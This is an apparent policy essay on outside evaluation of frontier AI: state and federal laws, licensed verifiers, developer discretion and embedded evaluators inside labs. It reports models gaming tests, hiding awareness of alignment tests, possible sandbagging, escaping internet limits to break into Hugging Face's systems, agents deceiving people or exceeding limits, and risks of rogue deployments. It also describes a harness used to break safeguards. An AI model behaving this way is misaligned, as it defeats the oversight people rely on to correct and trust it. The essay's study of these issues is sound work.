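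Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. His *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers, and recalls that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. That seems workable, since the NSA could keep its attack scenarios classified while CAISI published what doesn't depend on them.

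The James Madison Institute would prefer to let developers decide whether to share models with CAISI. This removes the government's leverage only if a company can decline without being punished, and few companies would count on that after June 2026.

### Licensing private verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. The authority can also withdraw the licence. The nonprofit Fathom is the idea's most active promoter. A California legislative analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the source of the state's bill. In Fathom's own polling, 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Polls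 by a proposal's sponsor should be treated with some caution, but the idea has support in both parties.

The case for licensed private verifiers is mostly about speed. A government agency hires on government pay scales and may need months of consultation to change a rule. A private verifier can match the labs' salaries, buy computing power when it needs it, and drop a benchmark as soon as it becomes too easy for current models. Supervising a few verifiers also takes fewer specialists than testing every model, which matters for a body with as few staff as the European Commission's evaluation unit.

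Early drafts of California's SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies could certify AI models and withdraw certification. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing rebutted that presumption. Certification was voluntary, but developers without it would have had less legal protection.

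Legislators dropped the presumption, and under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending a verifier that has, for example, misrepresented its qualifications. The law does not require any developer to engage an IVO, so the verifiers California recognises will have no guaranteed customers. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

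### What the state laws require

None of the five main state laws requires an outside evaluation before release. Illinois requires an outside audit of the company's compliance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure. California's SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot create verifiers that companies can choose to use.

| Law | Whom it binds | Outside scrutiny | When | Who chooses the outsiders |
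|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None required; they must describe how they use third parties to assess risks | Since 1 January 2026 | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required; same description | From 1 January 2027 | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual compliance audit | Audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer, within legal limits |
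| California SB 813 | No developer | Voluntary assessment by designated IVOs | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 | The state designates IVOs; a developer may hire one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No developer | Voluntary assessment of AI systems against state standards | Passed in May 2026 | The state approves up to five IVOs |

The first three laws define a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three focus on catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, for example by helping to make a biological weapon,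 carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

Illinois comes closest to regulating outside evaluation at the moment of release. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every quarter. These summaries cover the period before release, which the European Code covers only lightly, but the developer writes them itself.

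The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

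If a developer's published safety framework promises that an outside team will test every new model for cyber risk, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, the auditor should catch that. But if the framework promises only in-house testing, and the staff use an easy benchmark, the company has kept its promise. The auditor may well find substantial compliance even though nobody outside the company has run the model. The audit also happens only once a year, possibly months after the release.

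Connecticut's pilot focuses more on AI systems already in use than on frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which sounds like a weaker version of the presumption that California dropped. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful there, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if a verifier lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

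### Capture and everyday harms

A licensed verifier can come to serve the companies it assesses. If developers choose their verifiers, a strict one loses business to a lenient one, and a licence may then give the lenient one authority it hasn't earned. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the labs' staff. People who share employers, friends and ideas about AI risk may overlook the same things, even when no money is involved. Developers also help write the rules. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

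Supporters answer that a public authority can suspend a licensed verifier for a conflict of interest, which it cannot do to a consultant that a lab hires privately. Payment rules can also help, and SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result. But suspension works only if the authority notices the problem. It would need its own technical staff to repeat some of the verifiers' work occasionally and check whether their passes were reliable. Licensing therefore reduces the government's need for expertise less than its supporters hope.

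Kalkar and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophe. Illinois and the main federal proposals direct verifiers to frontier models and mass harm, while most people encounter AI in a hiring system or a benefits office. The same model might draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may need an outside check. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal that difference. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to assess particular uses, and they warn that a field built around the labs' questions will be poorly equipped to answer anyone else's.

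Expert evaluators are scarce, and some harms cannot be undone. A rejected applicant can, at least in principle, appeal or sue, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. These are good reasons to examine frontier models before release, and to do that first. They don't justify licensing rules that recognise only expertise in catastrophic risk. Connecticut, which sets its own standards for risk and harm, has already avoided such rules. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need no independent verification at all.

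### The proposals in Congress

The most direct federal version of the IVO model came in the summer of 2026. A discussion draft in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed that verifiers licensed by CAISI audit frontier models twice a year. It would have protected those verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection is questionable because a verifier that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, though few small organisations could insure themselves against a catastrophe. The FRONTIER AI Act, which followed in July, would have had verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department assess the largest developers every six months. Under either proposal, a developer could have put a new model on sale between assessments.

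By early December three proposals led the field, and none was law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block a dangerous model:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This is licensing in the full sense, with a statute behind it.
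- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Kalkar and colleagues put the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The courts' role answers the complaint about arbitrary power. But an evaluation can't easily prove that a catastrophe is imminent, because it usually shows what a model can do under test conditions and gives little evidence of who will misuse it or when. A government with a worrying but uncertain result might have to allow the release.

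The MONITOR Act would settle who decides whether a model can be released and would bind every developer equally. But the regulator would need a standard for approving models, and the science of testing may still be too immature to provide one. The regulator might then hold back useful models on weak evidence if it is cautious, or approve nearly everything if it is hurried. Supporters can fairly answer that developers rely on the same immature science when they release models, and have a financial reason to interpret the results favorably.

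### State against federal rules

Developers complain that separate state laws could subject one company to several audits under different definitions, and the Trump administration sympathises. In December 2025 it issued an order to discourage state AI laws that conflict with its lighter approach, and asked Congress for a uniform federal framework that would override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). The June discussion draft and Anthropic's bill would override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite its wording. The three leading proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

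For frontier models, the conflict is smaller so far than the complaint suggests. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes, apart from the new audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements at least as strict as its own, and that developers can then comply with that instead. The 30-day framework is a poor candidate because it is voluntary and unpublished, and the order behind it doesn't mention audits. Unless Congress or a federal agency sets requirements that qualify before 2028, the largest developers will have to hire auditors for Illinois.

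## The case for leaving outside evaluation to the developer's judgement

Unless Congress acts, each American developer will decide whether outsiders test a model before release, even after the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) contains most of the reasons a developer would give for keeping that decision. The Forum presents the report as a description of its members' practice and doesn't argue against legislation. The other reasons come from OpenAI's posts and safety policies.

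### Why a developer would want the choice

According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can evaluate models rigorously and securely, and few people combine deep knowledge of a field like virology with the skill to draw out a model's abilities. If a law made outsiders test every model for every risk, those people could spend much of the year testing small updates. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It prioritised a longer assessment of OpenAI already under way. That seems a sensible use of a small team, though METR made the choice, not OpenAI.

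The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is also young and has no technical standards, so two outside teams may design such different tests that nobody can compare the results. A law could fix a single method, but it would then hold evaluators to that method after better ones appeared. Each additional person with access to a model without safeguards also increases the risk of a leak.

The developer also knows the most about its own model. Its staff have seen the internal results and know which scores were surprising or fell just below a danger threshold. Having outsiders examine those areas should teach more than having them examine everything. With gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI had outsiders review its retraining experiment because it thought independent tests would reveal little about the worst case. This is the best of the arguments, but a developer could use the same knowledge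 to keep outsiders away from areas where their findings might embarrass it.

### What the Forum wants from outsiders

Members of the Frontier Model Forum first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and test those. The Forum sees three uses for outsiders at either stage: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

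Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders can rerun a test. The Forum recommends this mainly for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, since a full rerun is expensive. Reruns can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring, or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Outsiders can also review a test's design early, while it is still easy to change. They might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They can also read the developer's whole argument for releasing the model and look for bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But people who only read documents will miss a safeguard that seems sound as described but fails in use.

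Robustness means that outsiders test the developer's conclusions with their own methods. The Forum's examples include METR's tests of autonomous AI research, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. This work is slow and expensive, but it can find dangers that the developer didn't think to look for. The Forum adds that a company's own staff could do some of it if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests, though this stretches the meaning of "third-party" considerably.

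Supplementation is closer to hiring a consultant. For example, a developer without a biosecurity specialist might bring one in to design a test, or a busy developer might take on extra people. The Forum thinks this is especially useful for specialised or classified subjects. It does less to verify the developer's claims, because the outsiders are helping to produce the evidence for them.

The Forum thinks the amount of outside checking a model needs depends on how close the model is to a threshold. For a model far below one, confirming a few results may be enough. For a model near or past a threshold, the Forum suggests that outsiders also run tests using their own methods. But the developer's tests determine how close the model appears to be. If a model near or past a threshold looked harmless because the staff used poor prompts, it would get only the lightest outside check.

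### OpenAI's playbook for testing agents

Testing methods have already changed a lot since the first chatbots. OpenAI explains in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that evaluators used to ask a model a question and judge the answer. An agent works through many steps, so its score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a failure. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session and kept the details the model still needed.

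OpenAI's main recommendation is to decide what a test is supposed to show and then choose the harness to match:

- To find out what a model can do at its best, use the strongest tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have.
- To compare models, give them the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, imitate the strongest credible attacker, including any software that the attacker would build.

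The UK institute followed the last of these when it broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the same trick across a long conversation and to many different malicious requests. If they had typed prompts by hand, they might have underestimated how much harm the trick could do.

Test scores also depend on the token budget. In one set of the institute's cyber tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI wants evaluators to call such a score a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attack that works one time in twenty is still a threat if twenty attempts are cheap.

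The playbook then asks evaluators to read samples of the model's work in every assessment and check that the score measures what it appears to measure. A score can mislead if the model refuses the task, already knows the answer from its training data, or faces a task that nobody could solve. The model may also cheat. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tests. Or the model may underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, and it still answered correctly. But in 52 percent of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes its good behaviour harder to trust.

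All this supports leaving methods flexible, since a law from 2023 that fixed the harness or the budget could well produce misleadingly low scores today. But OpenAI also wants future standards to require details of the claim, the harness, the budget and the validity checks. A law could demand those details and leave the method to the evaluator. The science being young is therefore a weak reason not to require an outside test, though it is a good reason not to legislate a method. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave.

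### What the companies promise

Developers describe their plans for outside testing in safety frameworks, the policies they publish on handling severe risks. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promises to have outsiders evaluate dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It will also have outsiders test the safeguards if it thinks the release warrants it and "if high quality third-party testing is available".

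OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, is looser still. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", whose recommendations inform the company's written justification for a release "as available and appropriate". The document is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework required by the EU Code, which obliges signatories to use outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. "May" therefore understates what OpenAI has agreed to.

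These phrases leave OpenAI to judge whether an evaluator is available and how hard to look for one. They also don't settle what happens if the only suitable team needs a month and the launch is in two weeks. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases, so a careful reader could notice that no outside evaluator had tested for cyber risk, but might never learn why.

Other companies write in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the youth of the science can't explain all of the shortfall. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider"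 or "as appropriate", even for serious decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but such wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a promise to do something when feasible is difficult to violate.

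### How developers have used their discretion

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. It repeated the comparison with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and added the French company Mistral. The table lists the outside testers each developer named for its leading model.

| Developer | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
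| OpenAI | GPT-5: SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's red team, and the US and UK institutes | GPT-5.5: SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and the US and UK institutes |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK institute, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: UK institute |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: outside groups, not named | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
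| Meta | Llama 4: none mentioned | Muse Spark: Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| xAI | Grok-4: outside groups, not named | Grok 4.1: none specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | GLM-5: none commissioned |
| DeepSeek | R1: none mentioned | V4: none mentioned |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: none mentioned | Qwen 3.5 Max: none mentioned |
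| Mistral | Not compared | Mistral Large 3: none mentioned |

The top half of the table is good evidence for leaving outside testing to developers' discretion. No American law required any of this testing, and OpenAI has continued it since. The UK institute tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Meta went from no known outside tester to eight, although some of the eight helped to design and interpret biology tests and may not have run tests of their own.

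The bottom half is equally good evidence against leaving outside evaluation to the developer's judgement. In 2025 xAI reported giving outsiders more than five weeks with a helpful-only model, the longest period of any developer in the comparison, but it didn't name them, so nobody could ask what they found. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey. Z.ai's tester in 2025 belongs to a Chinese government ministry and looked at "general safety issues". Z.ai answered "no" in 2026, but that question was about dangerous capabilities, so the answer doesn't rule out further general safety testing. Outsiders may have tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but the companies' silence gives customers no evidence to rely on.

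A legal duty hadn't clearly worked better than developers' judgement by then. xAI and Mistral both signed the EU Code's safety chapter, but neither named an outside tester. They may have relied on an exemption or kept the tests private, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules.

Even the companies that test most are selective. Google DeepMind had outsiders examine manipulation, including radicalisation and harm to democracy, while GPT-5.5's system card didn't cover manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better. OpenAI also finished its outside tests of GPT-5.5 only after staff across the company were using the model, whereas Meta finished before its own staff had such access. The Future of Life Institute found no mention, for any of the nine models, of outside experts verifying the developer's own dangerous-capability tests. The Forum calls this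 kind of check "confirmation" and suggests it may be enough for models far from a threshold.

### A bad result just before launch

Suppose that ten days before a launch, an outside team reports that the new model can break into well-defended networks, and a rival is about to release a similar model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would recommend what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision and could accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision.

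If a rival has already released a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit OpenAI, but it decides whether it has met them. The outside team needs permission to publish, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind has the same power over its own model cards.

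GPT-5.5 is a milder real example. The UK institute broke the model's safeguards. To its credit, OpenAI repaired them and later discussed the failure in its playbook, but the institute couldn't verify the repair.

Other voluntary promises have held up badly under competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit, with some citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Pausing is a much greater burden on a company than a few weeks of outside testing, so these retreats may exaggerate how easily a company would abandon outside testing.

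Defenders of discretion reply that reputation and liability keep developers honest. A company that released a dangerous model against an outside team's advice could lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators, and the team's report would help anyone who sued. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta's record is consistent with this, since it named eight testers and rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and its disclosure got worse.

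Liability can also discourage outside testing, because a company worried about lawsuits may not want to commission a report that could be used against it. Courts could correct this by treating the failure to get an outside test as negligent, but only if such tests were already normal in the industry. Claims after a catastrophe might also exceed what the company is worth, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make it more careful beforehand.

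### What evidence would decide it

The best evidence for discretion would be a documented case in which an outside evaluator found a serious problem, the developer voluntarily delayed a valuable launch, and a rival gained from the delay. OpenAI's changes to gpt-oss and GPT-5.5 show that it listens to outsiders, but not whether it would still do so at a large commercial loss.

Independent teams could also test models that went on sale without an outside evaluation. If they rarely found a danger that the developer had missed, developers would seem to be judging well which models need one. The European Commission can now enforce the rules. If signatories keep using the same evaluators for the same kinds of model, the legal duty has probably added little for them, though it might still change the behaviour of a company like xAI.

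Internal records could refute the view more quickly. The Commission has asked developers what they do with outside safety recommendations, and the answers might show that a company dropped a tester because it expected bad news. An accident would also be strong evidence against the view if it involved a risk the developer had judged not worth an outside check.

One incident counts against trusting developers to decide when outside evaluation happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An outside test at launch would have come too late. The paper recommends giving evaluators employee-like access inside the company, which METR first tried in March 2026.

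## The case for continuous access inside the company

METR, Apollo Research and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by a team at the AI governance research centre GovAI, conclude from cases like the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. They want outsiders to work inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

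### Too late and too narrow

METR's *Updates* include an argument from January 2025, before the incident, that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what could go wrong earlier. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, might start a "rogue deployment", with AI agents running inside the company without human knowledge or permission. It might also tamper with the training of its successor. Either could happen long before a launch, and the second could do lasting damage even if the company never released the misaligned model.

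Risk also depends on the company that runs the model. Suppose two developers use identical models to write code. One records everything its agents do, and its staff respond to alarms within an hour. The other has never connected its monitor to half of its agents. Evaluators who test both models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, would report the same result for both companies.

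A third problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have deeper access, including white-box access. People inside the company can also read records of the model's ordinary work outside tests.

METR's quick check of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows the limits of evaluating a model from outside the company. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for a ceiling on its abilities, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on trends in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests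 and more information. As models become able to solve the hardest available tasks, outside evaluators have to rely more on what the company tells them.

### METR's report on four companies

In early 2026 METR tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It asked what AI agents at these companies could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

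According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action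 to gain long-term power.

Private information mattered most for the finding about safeguards. METR could tell from details of the models' architecture that each company's most capable model could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring what the models write was likely to work. Outsiders could hardly have established this by sending prompts through an API.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found previously unknown weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

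METR concluded that assessing a company periodically is much more promising, at least for misalignment, than assessing a single model when it goes public. The July break-in is an argument for going further, to continuous access. METR had studied OpenAI's models and safeguards that spring and given a general warning, but its review could not cover how OpenAI would set up a particular test in the summer.

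### How an embedded assessment works

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have on-site inspectors. For AI, the GovAI team wants evaluators to examine at least three things: the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the permissions and security controls that limit those agents, and the alignment of the models throughout their lifecycle.

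The evaluators can learn from systems, people and documents, and check each against the others. For example, the company may state in a policy that a monitor covers every agent, but an engineer might mention an exception over lunch. The evaluators could then use the logs to find out how much work the exception covers. If they had received only the policy, they would probably never have asked about exceptions.

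Under the proposed standard, evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as their developers intend. Evaluators should also get anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which evaluators have to justify each request.

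Giving evaluators access on site can be safer than giving them the same access remotely. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model or remove its safety controls. An evaluator in the developer's offices can use a company computer and leave the sensitive material where it is. A developer could instead build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but it would have to keep the copy up to date, and the evaluators would struggle to verify that it matched the original.

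An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have finished, or continue indefinitely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, so that evaluators can follow changes and check whether fixes work. Serious incidents and material changes should also trigger targeted investigations. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, the fallback is a periodic review of flexible length, with follow-up after major events. Evaluators could also come at the developer's invitation or unannounced. An invitation is the weakest trigger, since a company that chooses the date can put things in order before the evaluators arrive.

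Evaluators first raise concerns with a senior employee who is responsible for safety and formally accountable for the company's response. If a serious problem remains unresolved, they go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also publish a detailed report at least every quarter, which lists the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer responds with a public plan. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns that the company has failed to address should go to a government body.

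Suppose the evaluators find that a large group of agents escapes monitoring, and the developer decides that a repair would delay training by two weeks. The evaluators can complain to the responsible executive and then to the board, and they can mention the problem in a report that may be three months away, but training continues in the meantime. A government body with the power to intervene would be most useful in a case like this, but the proposal leaves that step until later.

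### Apollo's four claims

Employee-like access gives evaluators far more material than a small team can read, so they have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that they start from the developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and publicly report what they find. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the company's decisions.

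The design concerns scheming, and in particular what Apollo calls subversion: a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer has to be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
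2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Checking the first claim requires access to the training process. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. An evaluator who has only the final model can't see when this tendency began, and would struggle to work out which part of training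 encouraged it.

The second claim is the closest to ordinary pre-release testing and has the same problem, which is that models can recognise tests. Evaluators check the third claim by searching the records of real work. One clear attempt at subversion would refute it, but finding none supports it only as far as the records are complete and the search is good. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, clean records would be weak evidence that it had never tried.

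Apollo Research argues that outsiders should do this work, while conceding that the developer knows its own training runs better. An outside team can examine sensitive details and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Detecting scheming is also not central to selling a product, so one specialist team can build up the expertise and use it at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal practice, instead of a favour from one cooperative developer. Apollo would itself get some of this work, but its argument for pooling expertise is good.

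Evaluators working from a list of claims could also miss problems that no claim covers. Apollo's four claims, for example, would not cover the theft of a model or its misuse by an employee. The GovAI team wants embedded evaluators to eventually widen their search to "unknown unknowns". Until then, a team using Apollo's design would do well to keep some time free for leads that fit none of the four claims.

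### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as part of his call to pace AI development. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support but did not make the same commitment.

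Anthropic then set out a plan, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for evaluators from several organisations to see internal processes, systems and data much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track several measurements, including how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. The plan is close to the standard the GovAI team recommends.

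The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed, contains a weaker commitment. According to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could arguably keep that promise by hiring a firm to test a finished model through an API. A company that made both commitments could therefore meet this one without meeting the other.

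### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic's first named partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

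The clearest step came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. The March pilot had involved one person for three weeks.

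METR had quite different access for two of its reviews that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of its August risk report, because METR had taken on the job before the new arrangement. They called their review relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in early November, Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

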